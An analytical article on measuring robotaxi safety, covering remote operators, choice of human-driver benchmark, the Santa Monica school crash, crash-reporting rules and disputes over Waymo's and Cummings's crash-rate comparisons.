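Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no remote driver in any of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

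Loynds writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is bound to be true, since a takeover that ends safely does not produce a crash report, so the five crashes do not show that remote driving is dangerous. To find out whether it is, researchers would need to know how many times operators took over and how far they drove.

These crashes belong in the record of Tesla's service, because that service includes its remote operators. In a record of the software alone, it would be wrong to blame the software for an operator's steering, but leaving the crashes out would hide the fact that in four cases the software could not finish the drive without help.

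Waymo says its remote staff give the car information when it sends a request, while the software keeps control of the driving. A worker may confirm that a traffic light is dead, for example, or say whether a school bus has its signals on. This is a good answer to the suggestion that remote workers secretly do a safety driver's job. A helper who joins only on request cannot catch an error that the car has not detected, and a request takes too long to help when a child runs into the road. Removing the helpers would not make Waymo's crash rate 100 times higher, as happened in the worked example when the supervisor was removed.

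The cars' record still depends to some extent on remote helpers. If a helper doesn't answer, the car has to wait or decide for itself. Waiting mostly blocks traffic, but a wrong decision could cause a crash. Helpers can also make mistakes, as one did in the Austin school-bus incident. Waymo's downloadable files cover miles, crashes and benchmarks, but not requests for help, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars need help or what would happen without it.

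Using remote helpers doesn't make it unfair to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, because the helpers are part of the service that passengers and other road users encounter. Their role matters more when predicting future crash rates. Requests for help already overwhelmed the staff during the San Francisco power cut. If Waymo expands from 4,000 cars to 20,000, its past record will be a good guide only if the number of helpers grows with the fleet or the cars need them less often.

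## Which human driver is the standard

In arguments about driverless cars, "a human driver" can mean at least six different kinds of driver, and a fleet may be safer than some of them and more dangerous than others.

| Human standard | Who it describes |
|---|---|
| Average of all driving | Everyone now on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers (the status quo benchmark) |
| Median driver | The person in the middle when all drivers are ranked by risk |
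| Sober and attentive driver | Someone who is unimpaired and watching the road, but who may still drive too fast |
| Careful and competent driver | Someone who also anticipates danger and adjusts to it |
| Professional driver | Someone who drives for a living, such as a bus driver |
| Driver of a new car | Anyone in a recent model with current safety equipment |

Researchers can calculate the average driver's crash rate from crash and mileage records, and similar rates for drivers of new cars from insurance claims and for ride-hailing drivers from crash data. They can't get a crash rate for careful and competent driving from records because it is a standard of conduct.

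### Why the average driver is not typical

Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired people drive 5% of a city's miles and that an impaired mile carries 10 times the crash risk of a sober one. If the risk of a sober mile is 1, the average risk is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

The average rate is 45% higher than the sober rate, even though 95% of the driving is sober. A driverless car that is 20% safer than average is therefore still 16% riskier than a sober driver (0.8 × 1.45 = 1.16). It would have to be 31% safer than average to match the sober driver.

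Real risk is also very uneven, especially for fatal crashes. NHTSA attributes about 30% of American road deaths to crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. In its 2013–2014 national roadside survey, only 1.5% of drivers tested on weekend nights were over the limit, and drunk driving is more common then than at most other times. Even if the 1.5% applied to all driving, drivers over the limit would account for about 28 times as many deaths per mile as everyone else. The average death rate would be about 1.4 times the rate for the other drivers, close to the invented figure.

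The difference is smaller for less serious crashes. The IIHS researchers found an incapacitated driver in only 10% of crashes, so excluding them would lower the average rate by no more than about 10%, although the sample did not cover the hours after midnight.

The choice of human driver matters most when a driverless car's crash rate is near the human average. Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would still be a 74% reduction compared with sober drivers if the average crash rate were 1.45 times the sober rate. The advantage would disappear only if the average were more than five times the rate of the drivers chosen as the standard.

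The median driver is harder to identify, because crash totals do not show how risk is divided among people. In the invented city, the impaired miles might all belong to the same 5% of drivers, who are always impaired. The median driver is then sober, and 95% are safer than average. Or every resident might drive impaired 5% of the time, so that all have the same risk and the median equals the average. Individual crash records would take many years to show how risk is divided. At one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year averages about one crash every 25 years, so the median driver has none in any given year.

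*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) reports an online survey of American drivers, most of whom believed they were safer than average. Most also wanted driverless cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Psychologists call this belief in one's own superiority the better-than-average effect and often treat it as an illusion, though most drivers can be safer than the mean when a few cause much of the harm. No more than half can be safer than the median, and a driver's confidence is poor evidence of their rank. Nees concludes that a car safer than the average human driver may still not be safe enough for most drivers to accept it.

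### Modelling an attentive driver

A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would be a useful benchmark, but it is difficult to estimate. Goodall has proposed estimating it from recordings of everyday driving, using only the periods without risky behaviour. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, doubt that this would show what happens when people give up a bad habit. They cite a study in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

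Scanlon and colleagues work at Waymo, which first released their study in 2022. They simulate how an attentive person would respond to a particular danger, rather than estimating a crash rate. Their model of this driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless somebody takes evasive action.

The hardest part is deciding how soon the simulated person reacts. In a laboratory, a researcher can measure the time between a brake light coming on and the subject pressing the pedal. In real traffic there is often no clear moment at which to start the clock, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out. Waymo's model starts it when something contradicts the driver's expectations:

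1. The researchers state what the driver expects, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning left, and the surprising alternative, that it will turn now.
2. They mark the moment when evidence for the alternative first appears, and the moment when the evidence is complete.
3. A statistical model converts the interval between these moments into a response time. Waymo fitted it to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road.
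4. The simulated driver then brakes, or brakes and swerves to one side. Braking reaches its maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds.

People take longer to respond to a danger that develops slowly than to a sudden one. Waymo says that traditional methods don't account for this, so the response times they predict are too long for sudden emergencies and too short for gradual ones.

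In the 16 Chandler simulations that required hard braking or swerving, Waymo's software avoided a crash in 12 and the model in 10. Both avoided a crash in all seven that involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or a head-on approach, so the difference came from the nine conflicts at intersections. In all six of the model's collisions, another vehicle had turned left across its path, and in three of them the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. The software did better mainly because it responded earlier. It removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the model.

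A difference of two crashes is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all six cases where the model crashed, so the result does not depend only on the two it avoided.

Waymo describes NIEON as a driver who "does not exist in the human population", because nobody pays attention all the time. This makes it a much harder standard than the average crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues explain that a person who always responded to conflicts with average skill would probably crash far less often than the average driver. Such a person would avoid the lapses that real people have when they are tired or looking at a phone.

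In another respect NIEON is undemanding. It takes over from the Waymo car at the start of the conflict, at the car's existing speed, so it cannot show whether the car should have been going more slowly. In one Chandler case, the human driver in the original crash had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the Waymo software drove at the limit. The model started at the higher speed and reacted too late to reduce it, so its simulated crash carried a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real one. Scanlon and colleagues say that their comparison covers only the response to a conflict, and that judging how well a car avoids conflicts would require another model.

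### The Santa Monica crash

This limitation became important on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the crash using video from the car and a school camera. At about 8:30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and continued with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV, into the Waymo's path. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

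According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. The company said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. It called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

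Koopman (2026) objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers only what happens once the child is visible. He argues that a careful and competent driver would have seen the risk in a school drop-off and been more cautious before anyone ran out. He made the related point to Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records.

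Waymo's own figures allow a rough check of how much a slower approach would have helped. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. For the Waymo car that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, and for the modelled human it is 17² − 14² = 93. Subtracting these amounts from the square of a lower approach speed, and taking the square root, gives the speed at impact:

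| Approach speed (mph) | Impact speed with Waymo's braking | Impact speed with the modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | No impact | 11 |
| 11 | No impact | 5 |
| 9 | No impact | No impact |

The calculation assumes the child would have been in the same place. It also leaves out the shorter distance a slower car covers before its brakes act, so it probably overstates the lower impact speeds.

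Waymo and Koopman can both be right, because the comparison depends on how fast the human driver approached. At the same approach speed, the car's faster response made the impact much gentler. Waymo's claim of a safety benefit therefore holds against an attentive human who approached at 17 or even 15 miles per hour. But a human with the slower response who had slowed to 11 miles per hour before the emergency would have hit the girl no harder than the Waymo did, and one who had slowed to 9 would have missed her. The Waymo would have stopped in time from 15.

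Whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly is a matter of judgement. The car was well below the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car had recently turned out of a junction, so it may have been holding its speed down because of the school or still accelerating. The NTSB does not say which. Koopman, who wrote about a week after the crash, contrasted a careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit, but acknowledged that he did not know whether the car had adapted its driving.

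Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks the car was probably breaking the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. That is possible, but gentle acceleration would have been enough to take it from 15 to 17 mph in the distance available. Newton also reports that NTSB concluded the car had not behaved recklessly, but NTSB's account does not include that conclusion.

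NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March and, as of September, had not given a probable cause. NHTSA opened a separate investigation five days after the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) raises Koopman's question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

NHTSA first wrote that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB later reported that the SUV and the vehicle she had arrived in were both queuing at a stop sign. The correction slightly strengthens Koopman's case, because a child is quite likely to get out of a car queuing outside a school.

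### A model that claims to be careful

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver and says it can represent how a person anticipates a risk and avoids a conflict altogether. If ReD does this reliably, it would resolve much of Koopman's objection.

In the model described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a simulated driver continually predicts what another vehicle might do next, normally assuming that it will obey the rules of the road. When the vehicle does something else, surprise builds up until it crosses a threshold, and the driver makes a new plan. The model scores possible plans by how well they avoid a collision or make it less severe, keep a safe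 margin, maintain speed, stay in lane and avoid harsh braking or steering. It also includes human limits, such as the fifth of a second a driver needs to move a foot between pedals.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane, and a vehicle at a junction turns into the driver's path without giving way. They adjusted the settings by hand to fit the first two, then tested the same settings on the junction. The model closely reproduced people's responses there too, which is good evidence that it was not merely tuned to particular cases.

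But in all three situations another vehicle does something unexpected and the driver has to react. None includes a pedestrian, or a hazard that the driver should suspect before seeing it. The tests therefore support ReD as a model of how people respond to emergencies, but don't show whether it would slow down beside a queue of cars outside a school. The assumption that others will follow the rules is reasonable for a car on a main road but may be wrong for children, so a careful driver near a school slows down before any child breaks the rules.

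### Careful and competent driving in law

British law already judges human drivers against what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Falling below that standard is careless driving, and falling far below it is part of the test for dangerous driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the idea to automated vehicles by requiring the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them.

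A vehicle can achieve one of these aims without the other. The car in the invented example is 20% safer than average but 16% riskier than a sober driver. It would make the roads safer if it replaced a typical mix of driving, but it would still be less safe than a careful and competent driver, who is at least sober. The Act requires more than an improvement on the average.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses the phrase more narrowly. One of the regulation's annexes contains a model of a competent and careful human driver for comparison, according to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. Scanlon and colleagues criticise the regulation for relying on fixed response times, since how quickly people react depends on the situation. A fixed model lets a manufacturer test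 a system before selling a car, but it reduces careful driving to prompt braking in a few specified events, which is a small part of what a British court would consider.

The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as recognising risks in time and "competent" as having excellent driving skills. By these definitions, NIEON models competence, whereas the dispute over Santa Monica is about care. This emphasis on competence over care is common. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) finds that simulated tests of driverless cars concentrate on avoiding collisions, and that current methods do not match what regulators require for authorisation.

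One difficulty is that the standard is vague. Thieme and colleagues observe that normal behaviour is harder to describe for car drivers, who differ by age, experience and country, than for highly trained staff who follow set procedures, such as nuclear plant operators. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay from a newsletter that favours driverless cars, adds that two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong. Engineers have to specify in advance how cautious a machine should be, whereas courts can judge human drivers after the event.

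Judging after the event also invites hindsight bias. If every crash counts as proof that the car should have been more careful, no driverless car can meet the standard. The essay replies that pilots and doctors face similar reviews, and their professions have developed standards that are not arbitrary. It also argues that the objection is weak in the Santa Monica case, because any experienced driver would have recognised the signs of danger beforehand. Investigators could reduce hindsight bias further by measuring how fast people drive down the same street at drop-off time on mornings when nobody runs out. The case against the Waymo is strong if most of them slow to 10 miles per hour and weaker if they usually drive at 20, though even then most of those drivers may be careless.

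A larger concern in the essay is how such reviews would develop. Companies' explanations after each crash could become unofficial rules, and the companies might then avoid complicated streets where any single crash would be hard to defend. The essay proposes setting clear rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones and roadworks. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would state beforehand that a bad outcome does not prove fault. This division is sensible, but the Santa Monica crash shows how hard it is to draw the boundaries. The car hit the girl in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, just outside one with a 15 mph limit, so a rule tied to the slower zone would not have applied.

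A stricter standard can also lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer-than-average fleet off the road. In the invented city described earlier, the fleet has 27 vehicles in injury crashes over 20 million miles, and residents would have had 54 over the same distance. Suppose regulators suspend the fleet for a year while the company meets a stricter standard, which lowers the fleet's crash rate by 10%. The suspension adds 27 crashed vehicles and the improvement prevents 2.7 a year, so the improvement takes ten years to offset the suspension.

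This is a serious argument against suspending a good fleet to make small improvements, but a poor one against slowing the fleet down near schools, because it could keep operating. Slowing from 17 to 10 miles per hour for 100 metres adds about nine seconds to a trip. Changing Lanes replies more broadly that the same reasoning would justify any system with a better crash rate than the average driver, however it behaved around children.

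### Matching the driver to the question

To predict how a driverless service will affect the number of crashes, researchers should compare it with the driving that it replaces. The average of all driving is a good approximation only if the service replaces a typical mix. The effect of the invented car with a risk of 1.16 depends heavily on who stops driving:

| Impaired share of the miles replaced | Average risk of those miles | Effect of the driverless car on crashes |
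|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 16% more |
| 1.8% | 1.16 | No change |
| 5% | 1.45 | 20% fewer |
| 20% | 2.80 | 59% fewer |

The same driverless cars could prevent many crashes if they mostly took people home from bars, but could cause additional ones if they mostly carried sober commuters. A city can't tell from the average which result it will get. For a government choosing between driverless cars and better conventional ones, the driver of a new car is the more relevant comparison, as Koopman has argued.

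A car's duty of care to the people around it should be judged against a careful and competent driver, or against a professional driver if the car carries paying passengers. Changing Lanes points out that people already judge a bus driver who hits a child near a school more severely than an ordinary motorist. A low crash rate does not show that a car took proper care on a particular occasion, just as a surgeon's good record does not excuse a careless operation. A single careless act also does not show that the whole fleet is dangerous. Waymo's cars may well have prevented many injuries in Los Angeles even if NHTSA finds that one of them drove too fast past a school.

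For a passenger deciding how to travel, the relevant human is whoever would otherwise drive, and sometimes the alternative is not a car. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites the transport researcher Todd Litman, who reports that drivers die at 10 times the rate of public transport passengers. Someone with a good bus service may therefore be no safer in a driverless taxi, even if it drives much more safely than the average motorist.

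For people who would otherwise drive themselves, the safer option can change within a day. In the invented example, a sober resident going to a restaurant has a crash risk of 1 if she drives and 1.16 if she takes the driverless car. If she drinks too much at dinner, her risk on the way home is 10 if she drives and still 1.16 in the driverless car.

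## Which crashes are counted

By the end of October 2023, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1.76 million miles in San Francisco. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the city. The researchers, all Waymo employees, found that the cars' rate was 57% higher than the human rate or 90% lower, depending on which crashes they counted.

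| Crashes counted | Waymo cars involved | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | 29 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 57% more |
| The same, without impacts that changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph | 14 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 24% fewer |
| Reported to police | 3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 71% fewer |
| Any injury | 1 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 90% fewer |

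The first difference could be due to chance and the last depends on a single crash, so neither is a good measure of how safe the cars were. But every row covers the same city, fleet and miles. The direction of the difference changes because most of the cars' crashes were very minor, and records of minor crashes by human drivers are so poor that researchers have to estimate how many there were.

### The Standing General Order

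The Waymo counts come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021. As IIHS points out, NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and enforce recalls. A low threshold for reporting makes sense for that purpose. At first, a company had to report any crash on a public road that caused, or allegedly caused, property damage, injury or death, if the automated system had been on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The rule also covered crashes that a company's car had allegedly contributed to without touching anything.

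The reports therefore include events that no human driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues found one report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, and others of cars being hit by the arm of a parking gate. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the crashes they examined.

There are more reports than crashes, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash, as General Motors and Cruise did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 filings and ended with 2,450 separate crashes, after removing duplicates and events that did not qualify. Driverless crashes are also hard to pick out, because Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator when nobody is driving, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes marked "None" from 2021 to 2024, 455 involved Waymo,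 so a researcher who relies on that field may present findings about Waymo as findings about driverless cars in general.

NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting crashes on 16 June 2025. Companies now have to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. They must still report smaller amounts of damage if the crash involved a single vehicle, or if their own car struck another vehicle or an object. An operator therefore has to report a crash in which its driverless car scrapes a van and does $400 of damage, but not one in which the van scrapes the car and does the same damage.

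No human crash record has a rule this lopsided. Waymo (2025) says in the release notes for its safety data that this difference makes a fair comparison of all damage impossible, and that it will stop publishing one. The company expects no effect on its comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must report as before. But a fall in a company's total reports after June 2025 does not necessarily mean that its cars hit fewer things, and a rise in the share of crashes where its car did the striking may come from the new rule.

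### Crashes that people do not report

Human records have the opposite problem. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, rely on an estimate that Blincoe and colleagues made for NHTSA in 2023 from police records, insurance data and a telephone survey. According to that estimate, about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of non-fatal injury crashes never reach the police. (Waymo's website gives the first figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, but the research papers use 60%.)

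Correcting for this requires a division:

estimated crashes = reported crashes ÷ (1 − share unreported)

If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records include 68% of them, and dividing the recorded crash rate by 0.68 to correct for this raises the benchmark by 47%. If 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, dividing by 0.4 makes the benchmark for those crashes two and a half times as large.

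Waymo applies the injury adjustment in its headline comparison, which sets 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. Changing the assumed share of unreported crashes changes the result:

| Injury crashes assumed unreported | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 10% | 2.85 | 76% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

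Waymo has an advantage even without the adjustment, which adds eight percentage points to it. For a fleet only slightly better than human drivers, the adjustment could reverse the result. An injury rate 20% below the adjusted benchmark would be 18% above the unadjusted one.

Applying the 32% to particular cities is a weakness because the figure is national. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location and that it cannot easily put a margin of error on an estimate that combines several sources.

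California police must send injury crashes to the state database, but some agencies send only part of their property-damage crashes, or none. In the 2022 benchmarks, 68% of the vehicles in San Francisco's police-reported crashes were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because many of San Francisco's minor crashes are missing from the data, rather than because its crashes are more than twice as harmful. If so, the human rate of 10.5 in the first table is too low and the 57% excess is too high.

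Nobody knows how many crashes are missing from police records. Blanco and colleagues (2016) used recordings from instrumented private cars to estimate that 84% of property-damage crashes go unreported, which would make the true count more than six times the police count. Flannagan and colleagues (2023) recorded ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 70% fewer per mile, even including crashes that happened while they were parked. But the recorded ride-hailing crashes include events such as hitting a kerb without damage, so this benchmark is probably too high. Kusano and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence on minor damage is inconclusive.

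Researchers can also leave the human records unchanged and remove the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, as the IIHS researchers did. This avoids the national estimate, but researchers must judge each crash.

### Crashes or crashed vehicles

Choosing the wrong unit can also reverse a comparison. The national rates given earlier, 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, come from the 5,930,496 crashes and 10,528,849 vehicles in police records for 2022.

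Suppose a fleet has 2.5 cars in police-reported crashes per million miles. That is 24% below the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, which is the correct comparison. Comparing it with the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles would wrongly make the fleet look 32% worse than people. The same mistake would reverse the result for any fleet with a rate between 1.9 and 3.3.

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations by researchers from companies, insurers and universities, lists three main obstacles to a fair comparison: mismatched units, differences in reporting and differences in driving conditions.

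### The dispute over Cummings's figures

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, concluded in a 2024 paper that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano and colleagues rejected this because Cummings had compared Waymo's reports of any damage with human crashes serious enough to be reported to the police. She had also combined driverless miles with test miles that had a human supervisor.

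Their figures for San Francisco show what happens to the factor of four when the comparison changes:

| Comparison | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes with any damage, national police-reported rate | 16.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| The same crashes, San Francisco's police-reported rate | 16.5 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| The same crashes, San Francisco's rate with unreported crashes added | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
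| Police-reported crashes for both, San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.9 | 0.3 |

Waymo's researchers have an obvious interest in the outcome, but this argument is correct, and anyone can check it against public data. The factor of four no longer holds when the same kind of crash is counted on both sides of the comparison. The researchers' own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, still gives Waymo a higher rate of minor contacts than human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant.

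Cummings does not appear to have published a direct reply. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes a later study of hers, covering December 2021 to November 2023. It gives crash rates per 100 million miles of about 1,000 for Waymo, 224 for human drivers on non-interstate roads, and nearly 1,400 for drivers for services such as Uber. Cummings told Land Line that Waymo was "at best" on a par with those drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as the average motorist.

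Cummings's figure of 224 raises the same doubt as before, because much of her driverless data came from reports under the Standing General Order. It may also contain the unit error. Nationally, about 4.1 passenger vehicles are in police-reported crashes for every million miles driven on ordinary streets. Since a crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average, that is roughly 2.3 crashes per million miles, or 230 per 100 million, which is close to her figure.

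Cummings asked what was going on with the ride-hailing drivers, and part of the answer may be how their crashes were counted. Chen and Shladover (2024) used crash data that ride-hailing companies had given a California regulator, and found 15.5 crashes per million miles for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco and 14.1 for Waymo. Kusano and colleagues think those data probably include crashes that caused very minor damage. If Cummings's ride-hailing figure comes from similar data, it is a better match for Waymo's reports than her figure for the average motorist, and Waymo's rate is lower than the ride-hailing drivers' rate.

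According to Land Line, Cummings came to regard the crash rates as scientifically invalid and focused on what caused the crashes. That work does not depend on the disputed benchmark.

### Which outcomes match best

| Outcome | Driverless record | Human record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | Company reports, under a rule that changed in 2025 | Estimates | Poor |
| Vehicle towed | Company reports, including tows for company reasons | Police files | Poor |
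| Reported to police | Company reports and internal records | Police files, with gaps in California | Fair |
| Any injury | Any injury that somebody alleges | Police files, usually adjusted upwards | Fairly good |
| Airbag deployed | Company reports and video | Police files | Good |
| Serious injury or death | Police reports on the company's crashes | Police files | Good, but few cases |

Which crashes are reported to police depends on the law and on who decides whether to call them. Arizona's damage threshold for reporting was $300 in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. A company may also call the police after a bump that two private drivers would settle between themselves. Kusano and colleagues counted a Waymo crash as police-reported when officers indicated they would file a report, which probably biases the comparison somewhat against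 Waymo.

Injury crashes matter more and people report them more often, but somebody still has to decide which crashes qualify. Until October 2024, Waymo left out crashes in which the severity of an alleged injury was unknown. It began to include them after two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, examined its data. It also added a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the riderless bike tumbled into a Waymo car's lane. The contact with the car didn't injure the rider, but crash records for human drivers include injuries from any point in the sequence of events, so Waymo had to count this one too.

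Counting airbag deployments requires less judgement, because a sensor triggers the airbag in a hard enough impact, whether or not anyone complains of pain. Serious-injury counts are also comparable, because Waymo requests the police reports on its own serious crashes and uses the officers' classification, as the human benchmark does. Waymo does not adjust either category for unreported human crashes, so any that are missing make human drivers look safer than they are.

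The crash outcomes that match best between driverless and human data are also the rarest. Researchers cannot make up for the scarce data by assuming that a fleet with few minor crashes will have few deaths. The RAVE checklist warns against this assumption because minor and severe crashes often have different causes.

### Tow trucks and empty cars

Jang's study avoids the problem of missing mileage by comparing types of crashes rather than crash rates. It covers every company that files reports. A language model sorted the companies' accounts into the crash types used in federal data, and Jang compared the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a much smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These shares don't show whether automated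 cars crash less often.

Jang also found that tows are a misleading sign of severity. A tow truck took away only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Damage alone would not produce this pattern, because the automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it. Companies tow any car that can no longer drive itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. For this reason, Kusano and colleagues had decided not to compare tows.

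The choice of which crashes to count can create a false impression of a problem. When Jang counted any tow as evidence of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed to make up 10 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

Empty cars distort injury figures in the opposite direction. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it to hurt, but 52% of the driverless cars in Jang's crashes had nobody aboard. Teoh and colleagues found 48% in a smaller set of Waymo crashes. Jang compared how often crashes led to an injury:

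| Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 65.6% |
| All driverless cars | 28.1% |
| Driverless cars with someone aboard | 43.8% |
| Empty driverless cars | 13.8% |

The gap in severity between human drivers and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied driverless cars reduces it to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference. That share does not apply to Waymo's lower injury rate, which also reflects how rarely its cars crash.

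A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's rate of injury crashes might rise from 0.67 to 1.04 per million miles if all its cars were occupied, which is still 72% below the human benchmark. The calculation multiplies Waymo's rate by 1.56 because occupied driverless cars had injuries in 43.8% of crashes, about 1.56 times the share for all driverless cars. Removing the adjustment for unreported human crashes as well leaves a reduction of 59%. The ratio comes from only 80 occupied cars, some of them other companies', but the calculation applies it to Waymo's whole record. Jang also cautions that cars carrying passengers may drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones.

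Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of its advantage, but argues that they cannot explain most of it. Its injury count includes people outside the car, and its airbags fire whether or not anybody is aboard. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is 82% lower than that of human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a strong reply, because an empty seat does not prevent a hard impact. Airbags are a poor guide to collisions with pedestrians, which seldom set them off, but a pedestrian's injuries depend little on whether the car is empty.

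Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. A passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied car. A city benefits when fewer people are exposed to crashes, though Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from driverless taxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

### Why fault is usually left out

Waymo's comparison includes every qualifying crash, whoever caused it. The company says fault is a legal determination, and police files rarely contain one that researchers can apply consistently to millions of drivers.

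Leaving fault out also prevents the tempting error of comparing the fleet's at-fault crashes with a benchmark that includes human drivers who were not at fault. In the invented city, 27 of the fleet's cars were in injury crashes over 20 million miles. Suppose that the fleet was at fault in five, a rate of 0.25 per million miles. This is 91% below the benchmark of 2.7. But if one driver was at fault in each of the city's 3,000 crashes, the human at-fault rate is 1.5 and the reduction is 83%.

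A crash count that ignores fault can make a careful fleet look worse than it drives. Many of the crashes that Kusano and colleagues counted happened while the Waymo car was parked or properly stopped. But such a count can also miss crashes that a car provokes without being hit. If the car brakes for no reason and two vehicles behind it collide without touching it, Waymo's comparison excludes the crash, because police records do not list vehicles that made no contact.

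Cummings considers sudden braking a serious problem. In her later study, nearly half of more than 200 crashes involving Waymo, Cruise and Zoox were rear-end collisions, about twice the share for human drivers. She attributes many of them to "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for something that is not there. The companies tend to blame inattentive drivers in the vehicles behind.

The doubled share of crashes from behind is weak evidence by itself. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 25 of them from behind, and a driverless fleet has 30, 15 of them from behind. The fleet's share is twice as high, 50% against 25%, even though drivers run into its cars less often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile, but the difference could be due to chance.

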